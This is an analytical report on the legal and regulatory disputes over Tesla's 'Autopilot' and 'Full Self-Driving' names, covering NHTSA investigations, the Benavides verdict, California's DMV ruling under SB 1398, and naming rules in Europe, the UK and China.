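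These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing they were engaged, so the car had not detected their inattention. The data show that many drivers reacted late, but not why. A driver may have looked away because of the product's name, because the car had steered well for months, or because a phone rang.

### The recall and the later investigations

On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled all its US cars with Autopilot, about two million vehicles. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but acknowledged that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that added controls and alerts but did not change the Autopilot name.

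When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another to check whether the remedy worked. Quartz, a business news site, reported that regulators were concerned because owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it. NHTSA later told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes after the recall, 14 of which involved a frontal collision or a driver accidentally switching off the system. Those crashes show that the update did not completely solve the problem. The number of crashes isn't enough to tell whether the crash rate fell without knowing how many miles the updated cars had driven.

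NHTSA opened a separate investigation into "Full Self-Driving" collisions in poor visibility in October 2024 and closed it on March 18, 2026, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The closure did not clear Tesla, because the agency moved the investigation to a more advanced stage, which typically precedes a potential recall, and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to heise online's *Tesla's remote control function*. One of the agency's concerns is whether the software warns drivers adequately. NHTSA does not seem to have published conclusions from this investigation or from its check on the 2023 recall.

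### Why crash data cannot isolate a name

Crash data, like the IIHS survey of regular users, make it hard to isolate the effect of a name, because systems with different names also differ in design, driver monitoring and the people who buy them. If cars with "Autopilot" crashed more often than cars with "ProPILOT Assist", any of these differences could be the reason.

Researchers also lack reliable crash rates. According to NHTSA, the crashes Tesla learns of automatically are mostly those that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deployed in just 18% of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021. Most of the other carmakers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes.

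Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that two companies' systems each drive 100 million miles and have 100 crashes. The first company's cars report every crash in which an airbag deploys, so it learns of 18. The second company waits for customers to contact it and learns of 6. Comparing known crashes per mile would make the first system look three times as dangerous, although the two are equally safe.

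In 2017 the NTSB recommended requiring carmakers to report both crashes and the miles driven with such systems switched on. In 2024 NHTSA still described Tesla's crash rate as uncertain, and it relied on the circumstances of individual crashes instead of a simple comparison of rates.

The best test would give new owners identical cars and software but choose at random which name they saw in the manual, in the app and on the screen. Even then, crashes would be an impractical measure. Suppose an inflated name raised the crash rate by 20% and both groups drove the same distance. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of crashes *n* in the group with the modest name would have to satisfy

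(1 + 1/1.2) ÷ n = (ln 1.2 ÷ 2.8)²

The left side is the approximate variance of the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' crash counts. The equation gives about 430 crashes for the modest name and 520 for the inflated one, a total of 950, which is twice the number of Tesla crashes NHTSA included from a period of more than five years.

Researchers would get an answer much sooner by using cabin cameras to measure how long drivers look away from the road. Tesla's switch to the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe in October 2026 would let them do this without a randomized trial. They could compare new European owners before and after the switch, then subtract any change over the same months among new owners in the United States, where the old name remained. The comparison would work only if Tesla did not also change the software, the monitoring or its advertising in only one of the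 two places.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver, but the victims in this case were bystanders. The main facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

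On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot along a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee overrode the limit with the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone, reached down for it and drove through a stop sign at a T-junction. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and pushed it into two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

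The owner's manual said Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere. In three months of owning the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which lock a driver out of Autopilot for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and went back to using Autopilot.

McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that he had to stay in control. According to the plaintiffs, he also believed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle. In the AutonoDrive experiment, drivers likewise knew the rule but overestimated the car's ability to avoid a crash.

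### How the plaintiffs used Tesla's marketing

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented the car, as Fortune (2025) reported. She also dismissed a claim of defective manufacturing. The jury considered only the claims that the design was defective and the warnings were inadequate, so its verdict is not a ruling that the name "Autopilot" is misleading.

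Marketing still mattered because of how Florida defines a defective design. Under one of the state's two tests, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. A name can raise that expectation and so help prove a defect, even if nobody treats the name itself as the defect.

The family's lawyers told jurors that Tesla had "set the stage" for the crash by overhyping Autopilot, according to the legal news service Law360. The design changes they said Tesla could have made began with the name, but they mainly argued that Tesla should have limited Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored drivers better and made the car brake for the Tahoe.

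The pretrial evidence included a Tesla video stating that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons" and several statements by Elon Musk. In 2016 he said that the car's radar would detect a dense object and brake even if the car could not tell what the object was. That claim relates more closely to the Key Largo crash than his forecasts about self-driving do, because it concerns whether the car would stop for an obstacle.

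Two days before the crash, Musk predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida summarized this as a claim that Autopilot did not require driver monitoring. But in the passage the court quoted, Musk said that Autopilot would need to detect hands on the wheel for at least another six months. Tesla had some reason to complain that forecasts about future cars could distract the jury from what the 2019 model could do.

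Little evidence connected the marketing to McGee. He recalled getting information from the car and thought he had probably watched videos online, including one of people driving it hands-free. There was no evidence that he had seen the "legal reasons" video or heard Musk's statements about the car, and he said Musk had not influenced his purchase. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, acknowledged that she had no study or data showing that the term "Autopilot" confused users. The 2018 IIHS survey could have helped show what the name suggests to the public, but not what McGee believed.

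The evidence also included Tesla's own survey of German owners. Tesla had publicized the finding that 98% understood they must stay in control, but 47 of the 675 owners, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself, so some owners evidently held both beliefs.

### Tesla's defense

In a motion filed after the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the only cause of the crash because he was speeding, not looking at the road, and had his foot on the accelerator. Tesla also argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the collision, that the manual contained clear warnings McGee neither read nor followed, and that its design met industry standards. More than 70 models offered driver assistance at the time, and only the Cadillac CT6 restricted it to approved roads.

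The argument that no other car would have stopped is a good answer to the claim about automatic braking, but not to the claim that Autopilot should not have been available on that road, or to a driver with 23 strikeouts. Cummings thought the safeguards in the 2023 recall would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day.

It is harder to say whether this would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that switching off Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The plaintiffs had to convince the jury that McGee would have left the phone on the floor, or at least looked up sooner, if he had not expected the car to manage without his attention.

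### How the award adds up to $243 million

On August 1, 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which $59 million was for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). It added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others. McGee was not a defendant in this case, having settled separately, so Tesla's total was

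0.33 × $129 million + $200 million = $242.57 million.

Punitive damages account for 82% of that amount, and much of the later argument is about them. Florida generally caps them at three times compensation. Tesla argues that the cap should be based on its own 33% share of the compensation, not the full $129 million. If it were based on the full amount, the cap would be $387 million and would have no effect. The table shows what Tesla would owe if the courts accepted its arguments about damages.

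| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury's award | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | $0 | $42.6 million |
| Total compensation cut to $69 million, no punitive damages | $22.8 million | $0 | $22.8 million |

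Tesla also asked for judgment in its favor, which would have left it owing nothing, or for a new trial. In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla then appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit court. On July 9, 2026, business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting the company. The states want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to the electric-car news site Electrek. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which led the business groups, lists the appeal as pending.

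Even if the verdict survives, it may not help drivers who say a name misled them. Marquette University Law School noted that in most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing from Tesla.

### The owners' class action

Other owners, who never crashed, complain that they paid for self-driving features Tesla did not deliver. In August 2025 a federal judge in California allowed some of them to sue as a group (Tushnet, 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*). The judge had to consider whether the owners were likely to have seen the same claims. Tesla has no independent dealers, and its Autopilot web page was typically the only detailed written description of the packages, so the judge thought buyers were very likely to have visited the site.

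Tesla replied that its written materials clearly described the technology as driver assistance and that some buyers had received individual warnings. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2025), the judge was not persuaded that this prevented a class action. A marketing expert for the owners had said the owners would not have spent thousands of dollars on the packages had they known the cars could not fully drive themselves.

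The ruling did not decide whether Tesla had misled anyone. A win for the owners would be based more directly on product claims than Benavides was, because the owners do not have to show that those claims made anyone drive less carefully. California regulators challenged similar claims in a separate case over Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, a misleading name can count as evidence that a product is defective. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use and any safety recall. The article does not mention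 names, but a name is clearly part of a product's presentation.

Under the previous directive, from 1985, a product's presentation already counted in deciding whether it was defective. The new directive makes clear that software is a product and makes it easier for injured people to prove their case when the technology is very complex.

The directive's test is what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what one buyer believed. A survey of what people understand by "Autopilot" could therefore be useful evidence but would not settle the matter. A court might decide that nobody was entitled to expect to be able to sleep while driving, whatever the car's name. Warnings are also part of the product's presentation, but according to the directive's introductory text, they cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

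A bystander like Angulo could recover more of his compensation from the manufacturer under these rules. If a defect and another person's actions both cause an injury, the other person's fault does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Using the Florida jury's figures, Tesla would have been liable for the full $129 million in compensation, although it could have tried to recover part of that from McGee. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

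A driver injured after trusting a misleading name would be in a weaker position, because a court can reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was also at fault. An owner whose only loss was overpaying for "Full Self-Driving" could not use the directive and would have to rely on consumer or contract law.

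## When is a product name unlawful? The California case against Tesla

In the United States, a product name is unlawful if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decisions. In December 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, decided that Tesla had broken the law by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla kept its licenses by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing. It still sells "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" there and has asked a court to overturn the decision.

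### The deception test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal agency for consumer protection, set out the usual test in a 1983 policy statement. To show that advertising is deceptive, the agency must establish three things:

1. The company said something, or left something out, that is likely to mislead customers.
2. Those customers are interpreting the message reasonably.
3. The point is material, which means it is likely to affect whether people buy the product or how they use it.

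The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was deceived. It treats a message as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable customers. California courts ask whether the message could mislead a significant portion of the public or of the customers the company is targeting. Neither standard sets a fixed percentage.

Regulators judge an advertisement by its net impression, the overall message that a reasonable consumer takes from it, including the fine print. That impression can be false even if every sentence in the advertisement is true. For example, a carmaker might show a driver reading a novel behind the wheel and state in small type that drivers must watch the road, but most viewers would remember the novel rather than the small type.

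A company has a better chance of defending a product name with fine print when the name is ambiguous than when it is plainly false, because fine print can explain a claim but cannot reverse it. In a 2008 case about Gerber fruit snacks, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that shoppers did not have to check the ingredients on the side of the box to correct misleading pictures of fruit on the front. In 2023 the same court was more lenient about a shampoo labeled "Nature Fusion" because the words on the front were merely ambiguous and the back label made their meaning clear.

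The law allows puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to treat as a factual claim. In the name "Super Cruise", "Super" is puffery because it describes nothing measurable, while "Cruise" tells buyers roughly what the system does. "Full Self-Driving" would be hard to defend as puffery because anyone can check whether a car drives itself.

### California's 2022 law on names

California's Vehicle Code already prohibited carmakers and dealers from advertising with statements that they knew, or should have known, were untrue or misleading. The state also had general laws against false advertising, fraud and deceptive sales practices. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed these general laws in *SB 1398 (Gonzalez)* when it considered a more specific bill.

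That bill became SB 1398, which applies to Level 2 systems. It took effect at the start of 2023, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's guide, *New California Law Regulating Semiautonomous Vehicles Effective on January 1, 2023*. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, under *California SB 1398 (Consumer notices of automated vehicles)*.

SB 1398 prohibits manufacturers and dealers from naming or marketing a Level 2 feature in language that "implies or would otherwise lead a reasonable person to believe" that it makes the car autonomous. California counts a car as autonomous from Level 3 upward. A name can therefore break this law if it would lead a reasonable person to believe that the car monitors the road by itself and alerts the driver when they need to take over, even if it doesn't suggest that the driver can sleep.

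The same rule covers names that imply any function the feature lacks. For example, the name "Intersection Assist" might be unlawful for a feature that could not recognize traffic lights, even if nobody mistook it for a self-driving system.

SB 1398 also requires a company to give the buyer or owner a notice when it delivers a new car with a Level 2 feature or adds one through a software update. The notice must clearly describe what the feature does and its limits. A company cannot use the notice to excuse a misleading name, and it can still be sued for negligence or a defective product. People who rent or borrow the car may never see the notice, though they are among the drivers most likely to depend on the name.

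The law does not list banned words. A list would be easier to enforce, but companies could get around it by inventing new names. The drawback of California's approach is that the state and the carmaker have to argue about what reasonable people believe.

### What the DMV accused Tesla of

The DMV began its case before SB 1398 existed. In the California DMV's *Accusation* (2022), it objected to four claims that Tesla had made, mainly on its website, on at least five dates between May 2021 and July 2022:

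- the name "Autopilot"
- the name "Full Self-Driving Capability"
- a statement that the system was designed for short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat"
- a description of a future journey in which the owner gets in, the car finds the destination in the owner's calendar if necessary, drives there, and then parks itself

The DMV argued that Tesla, by using the two names, told customers that its cars would operate as autonomous vehicles. It considered the names together with statements on Tesla's website, where a customer unsure what "Autopilot" meant could have read that the person in the driver's seat had nothing to do.

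Administrative law judge Juliet Cox heard the case. Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* explains that such a judge considers evidence and arguments from both sides in proceedings less formal than a court trial. Cox could only propose a decision, and the DMV, which had brought the case, then decided whether to adopt it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | The DMV accused Tesla of misleading advertising |
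| November 2023 | The DMV filed amended accusations |
| June 2024 | Cox refused to dismiss the case |
| July 21–25, 2025 | Cox held a five-day hearing |
| November 20, 2025 | Cox proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars for 30 days |
| December 16, 2025 | The DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty |
| February 13, 2026 | Tesla sued the DMV |
| February 17, 2026 | The DMV announced that Tesla had complied |

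*Tesla Faces License Suspension in California for Allegedly Misleading Autopilot Ads* (Agraz, 2025) reports that by the time of the hearing, the DMV was also arguing that the names violated SB 1398. The DMV planned to call two witnesses, neither of them a customer: the officer who had investigated the advertising and an expert from the SAE committee that sets standards for automated driving.

### How the judge assessed the two names

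Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes the main findings and adds its own harsh criticism of Tesla. Cox considered Tesla's marketing and surveys of people who had seen it, and treated the two names differently.

Cox found the name "Autopilot" misleading because it was ambiguous, though not "unambiguously false". Tesla has long said that the word refers to aircraft systems, which still need a pilot. But in Cox's view, a reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot does not need the driver's constant, undivided attention. She placed the name in "a long but unlawful tradition" of companies using unclear words to mislead customers while still being able to deny it.

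How strong the case against "Autopilot" looks depends on which false belief a judge asks about. In the IIHS survey, far more people thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot" than thought it was safe to read. If the unlawful message were "you may read a book", the name would have misled few people. Cox set a lower threshold by asking about constant attention, which a driver can fail to give without reading a book.

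Cox judged "Full Self-Driving" more harshly, calling the name "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that "no reasonable person" could take it literally, which resembles a puffery defense. Most people do not take it literally, but 44% of people in the Ipsos survey underestimated how much attention a driver using the system must pay, too many for Tesla to dismiss them all as unreasonable.

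Materiality was the easiest part of the test to meet. Customers paid thousands of dollars for these packages, and a driver who misunderstands how much supervision the car needs may use it dangerously.

### The reduced penalty and the two deadlines

Cox's proposed suspensions would have stopped Tesla from making or selling cars in California for 30 days. Tesla called this "draconian". Tesla's Fremont factory builds around half a million vehicles a year and employs about 20,000 people, according to Electrek. Cox replied that without the threat of suspension there was no reason to expect Tesla to stop misleading the public.

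The DMV accepted the judge's findings but not the full penalty. In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department announced that it would never enforce the manufacturing suspension and would give Tesla 60 days to address the name "Autopilot" before suspending its dealer license. Other reports, including Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025), put the deadline at 90 days.

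The Deep Dive's *Tesla Can Still Sell In California… For Now* explains that Tesla had 60 days to file a statement showing that it had fixed the problem, and the DMV then had 15 days to respond, while the suspension was on hold for 90 days. If Tesla had filed on the last day, the DMV would have answered by day 75, about two weeks before the suspension could begin.

To satisfy the DMV, Tesla could either stop using "Autopilot" for any system below Level 3 or show that the system with that name now operated at Level 3 or higher. The order therefore made "Autopilot" almost a protected term for Tesla, one the company could use only for a product that met a set standard.

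In response to the threat of a sales suspension, Tesla chose to drop the name Autopilot more than three and a half years after the original accusation. In January 2026 it stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, as reported in Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that this was enough to avoid the suspension, and Tesla's sales were never interrupted.

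The DMV had also asked for restitution for customers. Cox decided against it because the DMV had not established a measurable financial loss and determining each customer's loss would have been impractical. The order to change the name did not compensate customers, so those who want their money back have to rely on private lawsuits such as the owners' class action.

### Tesla's defenses

Tesla's main defense was that it had told customers the truth. At a hearing in June 2024, its lawyers pointed to many disclosures that the features needed active supervision, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). At the 2025 hearing, a Tesla lawyer said the company had explained this "clearly and consistently". In its accusation, the DMV quoted a disclaimer from Tesla's website that the features "do not make the vehicle autonomous".

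The DMV replied that this disclaimer contradicted the claims instead of explaining them, and so "does not cure the violation". In its trial brief it added that fine print elsewhere does not protect a company whose prominent product names give the wrong message. That answer is convincing for "Full Self-Driving Capability", since customers cannot reconcile the name with a statement that the car does not fully drive itself, but it is less convincing for "Autopilot". If that word is ambiguous, as Cox found, a clear explanation next to it could in principle settle its meaning. However, experiments with disclaimers give little reason for confidence that customers would notice and remember the explanation.

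Tesla also said that "Capability" in the name meant that cars would be able to drive themselves after software updates, not that they already could. Cox rejected this because Tesla had written, in the present tense, that the system "is designed" to make trips with no action from the driver.

Her answer does not settle every claim in the case. Tesla used the future tense to describe the car checking its owner's calendar, with phrases such as "all you will need to do". The DMV had allowed for this by accusing Tesla of advertising cars as equipped, "or potentially equipped", with such features. A forecast can also mislead if the company has no good reason to believe it. Musk has since acknowledged that millions of cars lack the computers and cameras for unsupervised driving. This shows that the forecast was wrong for those cars, but it does not show what Tesla knew when it made the forecast.

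Tesla's third defense was that California had tolerated the names for years. Tesla said the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). Automotive News Europe reported that the DMV had looked into Tesla's branding in 2014 and 2017 but, by Tesla's account, never told the company of a possible problem. In 2016 the DMV also decided not to ban "self-driving" and similar terms when it wrote rules on how companies describe autonomous technology. Tesla said it had relied on this "implicit approval".

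The DMV's delay is a fair complaint but a weak defense. American courts seldom let a company keep breaking a law that protects the public because an agency was slow to enforce it. Deciding not to ban a term altogether is also different from approving it for a car that cannot drive itself. SB 1398 gave carmakers direct notice that misleading names were unlawful, whatever Tesla could reasonably infer from the DMV's silence. Tesla kept selling Autopilot in the state for another three years.

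Tesla based its free speech defense on the First Amendment. According to Agraz, the DMV responded that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, and that a state agency cannot disregard a law as unconstitutional unless an appeals court has already ruled that it is. Cox therefore could not have struck down SB 1398 even if she had agreed with Tesla.

A court could take the argument more seriously, at least for "Autopilot". In *In re R.M.J.*, a 1982 case about lawyers' advertising, the US Supreme Court held that states may ban misleading advertising but may not completely ban potentially misleading information that could be presented in a way that does not deceive. Tesla could argue that an ambiguous name is only potentially misleading, and that California should have required an explanation instead of making the company drop the word. This argument would not protect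 a name that is plainly false.

### Did the DMV have to find a customer who was misled?

Tesla's last defense was that the DMV had not shown that anyone was misled. After the December decision, the company said "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". A spokesperson declined to tell Reuters how Tesla knew this.

The DMV did not need a customer who had actually been misled, because under the ordinary deception test an advertisement only has to be likely to mislead. SB 1398 likewise depends on what a reasonable person would believe. Cox applied that standard when she asked what a reasonable person could conclude from the name "Autopilot".

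The rule makes sense because misled customers may not complain to the regulator. A customer who overestimates a car may never discover the mistake, or may discover it in a crash. Those who do feel cheated may not think of complaining to the agency that issues their driver's license. They may instead call a lawyer to try to recover thousands of dollars, as some Tesla owners have done. Waiting for complaints would also mean acting only after the harm that advertising law is meant to prevent.

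A regulator applying the rule could still guess wrongly about what people believe, so surveys matter. According to Electrek, a poll by Tesla's own expert found that the names left roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do. A third would probably count as a significant portion of customers. However, Electrek does not give the poll's questions, and "partly confused" could cover anything from a dangerous belief to uncertainty about a minor feature.

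To test the disputed name fairly, an expert would compare answers about it with answers about a neutral name and count only the difference. Otherwise the result would include people who would misunderstand a driver assistance system whatever it was called.

### How "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" survived

Tesla had to give up "Autopilot" but could keep "Full Self-Driving" with an extra word, even though Cox called "Full Self-Driving" unambiguously false and "Autopilot" merely ambiguous.

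Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving" while the case was under way. DMV director Steve Gordon said, without elaborating, that the agency had narrowed its focus to "Autopilot" because of the changes to the other name. In February 2026 the DMV said the new wording made clear that the driver must supervise.

The DMV decided not to demand more, but it did not rule that the new name is lawful. Cox had noted the change and said Tesla could clarify its marketing further without burden. The DMV could still bring a new case under SB 1398.

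Tesla would have a reasonable defense, because the qualifier "Supervised" appears in the name rather than in small type and states the driver's main duty in one word. But the DMV argued in 2022 that a disclaimer does not correct a false claim by contradicting it. "Full Self-Driving" and "Supervised" arguably contradict each other too, since a car is not doing all of the driving if a person has to supervise it.

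The Ipsos survey suggests that the dispute would be close. Even with "(Supervised)" in the name, 44% of people still underestimated the attention required. Most of them had in mind something like a Level 3 car, which is close to the belief that SB 1398 prohibits companies from creating.

Not all of that confusion comes from the name. In the same survey, 27% thought that drivers could pay less than full attention with ordinary cruise control. If that figure is taken as the general level of misunderstanding, the name accounts for about

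44% − 27% = 17 percentage points.

This estimate is rough because the two questions were not identical, the respondents lived in the UK, and they had already answered questions about the unqualified name. But it is large enough that the DMV should have tested the new name on Californian drivers before accepting it. The DMV does not seem to have published such a test.

The DMV also treated the two names inconsistently. Its order seems to have ruled out "Autopilot (Supervised)", although that name would make more sense than "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", because pilots supervise an autopilot, while a fully self-driving car should not need supervision.

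### Tesla's lawsuit against the DMV

Tesla's complaint, dated February 13, 2026, is case 26STCP00629 in the Superior Court in Los Angeles. Tesla wants the court to vacate the DMV's order, which it says "wrongfully and baselessly" labels it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*).

The deadlines help explain why Tesla complied with the order and then challenged it, which Electrek found contradictory. Tesla would have risked a month without sales in its largest US market if it had refused to comply. It had until February 14 to seek court review, but the DMV did not confirm its compliance until February 17, so it might have lost the right to sue by waiting for the DMV's answer.

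In its complaint, Tesla repeats three earlier defenses. It says that the DMV presented no evidence that California consumers were actually confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing warnings (heise online, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, 2026). It also argues that the DMV had known about the names for years.

Although Tesla has already changed its marketing, it has practical reasons to keep contesting the finding. Crash victims and dissatisfied owners could cite the finding in their own cases. The owners' class action is also still in dispute. *Tesla Drivers Urge 9th Circ. To Preserve False Ad Class* (Chiem, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the owners urged the Ninth Circuit to let them keep suing as a group.

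Tesla's suit against the DMV seems to have had no reported ruling as of early December 2026. If Tesla wins, it will no longer have an official finding of false advertising against it, but it will not automatically be free to bring back "Autopilot", because SB 1398 will still apply. A win on the question of actual confusion would matter more, because if California's appeals courts eventually agreed that the DMV must prove that real customers were misled, the agency would need consumer surveys or testimony in every future case about a name.

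## How do other governments control the names of driver-assistance systems?

Outside California, authorities have used lawsuits, protected terms, advertising rules and vehicle approval to control the names of driver assistance systems. Vehicle approval has produced the clearest result. In October 2026 Tesla renamed "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" as "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, where it needed other governments' votes to sell the system across the European Union. But Tesla kept the name "Autopilot" after a German lawsuit over it. Nobody seems to have published data on whether either approach made drivers more attentive.

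### Lawsuits and orders in Germany and France

Germany's transport minister began by asking Tesla in 2016 to stop using the name "Autopilot", writing that it misled consumers, according to IBTimes UK's *Tesla must scrap 'misleading' Autopilot name, says German transport minister*. The letter had no legal force. Tesla kept the name and published its survey of German owners later that year.

A private association, the Wettbewerbszentrale (Central Office for Combatting Unfair Competition), then took Tesla to court. German law allows it to sue companies over misleading advertising. In July 2020 the Munich Regional Court ruled in its favor and banned Tesla from using "Autopilot" and related claims in its German marketing. The court found that the wording suggested the cars "are technically able to drive completely autonomously" (Page, 2020, *German court rules that Tesla's use of Autopilot 'misleading'*).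 Neither Autopilot nor the more expensive "Full Self-Driving Capability" package could complete a journey without human intervention. A year earlier, Tesla had promised German customers "full potential for autonomous driving" by the end of 2019.

Musk repeated the aviation argument on Twitter, and also pointed to the German word for a motorway, *Autobahn*.

The ban seems never to have taken effect. The German trade paper Automobilwoche noted that the judgment was not final, so Tesla kept using the name while it waited for an appeal hearing in October 2021. A higher Munich court then ruled for Tesla, although the result attracted little attention until the following August. According to *Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany* (Loveday, 2022), Tesla could keep "Autopilot" because visitors to its website could learn that the cars were not fully autonomous.

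The first German court considered what the wording suggests, while the appeal court considered what a person would know after reading the website. The California judge later rejected much the same defense and found "Autopilot" misleading despite Tesla's disclaimers. The German appeal ruling is easier to defend for buyers, who probably visit the site before spending tens of thousands of euros, than for people who rent or borrow a Tesla. It also assumes that people who read the correct information will act on it, which the experiments with warnings do little to support.

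The association did win one point. Tesla could no longer advertise a future feature with phrases such as "coming soon" or "by the end of the year", and had to give an expected delivery date. This remedy suits false beliefs about future updates, because customers can check a date, but it doesn't help drivers decide how closely to watch the road today.

France acted through a government agency's order rather than a lawsuit. In June 2025 the DGCCRF, the French consumer protection and anti-fraud authority, ordered Tesla's French subsidiary to end several deceptive practices, including claims that its cars could drive fully autonomously. The company had four months to comply or face a penalty of €50,000 a day. The agency had started investigating after consumers reported Tesla through a government complaints service.

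An agency can move faster than a court, but this penalty was small for a company of Tesla's size. A full year of it would come to

€50,000 × 365 = €18.25 million,

or roughly 0.02% of Tesla's annual revenue. The order did not end the use of "Full Self-Driving" on Tesla's European websites, where the name remained until October 2026.

### Protected terms in the UK

Britain has chosen to reserve certain words in advance. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two offences for businesses that market vehicles or driving technology in Great Britain:

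1. A business commits the first by using a protected term for a vehicle that the government has not authorized as self-driving. Ministers choose the protected terms in regulations.
2. It commits the second by telling customers something that is likely to confuse them about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, whatever words it uses.

To be authorized, a vehicle must be able to travel "autonomously", which the Act defines as being controlled by equipment, with no person monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 car can't meet this test, however well it drives, because the driver does the monitoring. The test therefore depends on whether a person has to supervise the car, which is also what names like "Full Self-Driving" mislead people about most.

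The first offence would be easy to prove. If ministers protect the term "self-driving", a prosecutor would only have to show that a company used it for an unauthorized car, and wouldn't need a survey or proof that a customer was misled. Adding "(Supervised)" probably wouldn't help the company, since it would still be using the protected term.

The list may still omit some names. Proposals for Britain have centered on terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless", which would cover "Full Self-Driving" but not "Autopilot". The second offence covers invented and ambiguous names, but a prosecutor would have to show that a name was likely to confuse people, as the California regulator did.

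Legislators also have to choose terms that mean the same thing to the public as they do in law. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that German traffic law uses "highly or fully automated" only for Level 3 cars, whose drivers must take over when prompted. A reader might reasonably expect a "fully automated" car to need no driver. A government bill from January 2026 would replace the phrase with "automated driving", partly to distinguish it from autonomous driving.

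The word "automated" may not be clear to everyone, since many people in the Ipsos survey underestimated what an "Automated Lane Keeping System" can do. Reserving the word for systems that qualify would stop companies from misusing it, but would not teach drivers what it means.

The British offences have had little effect so far. The Department for Transport consulted on the list of terms in 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. The regulations on protected terms do not seem to be in force yet.

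### China's advertising rules

Chinese regulators acted within weeks of a fatal crash. In late March 2025, three people died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier on a motorway in Anhui province. The car's driver-assistance system had been steering until seconds before the crash. On April 16, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in representatives of nearly 60 carmakers and suppliers and told them not to exaggerate what their systems could do, or to advertise driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving". It wanted them to use "combined driver assistance" instead and to state the level of automation.

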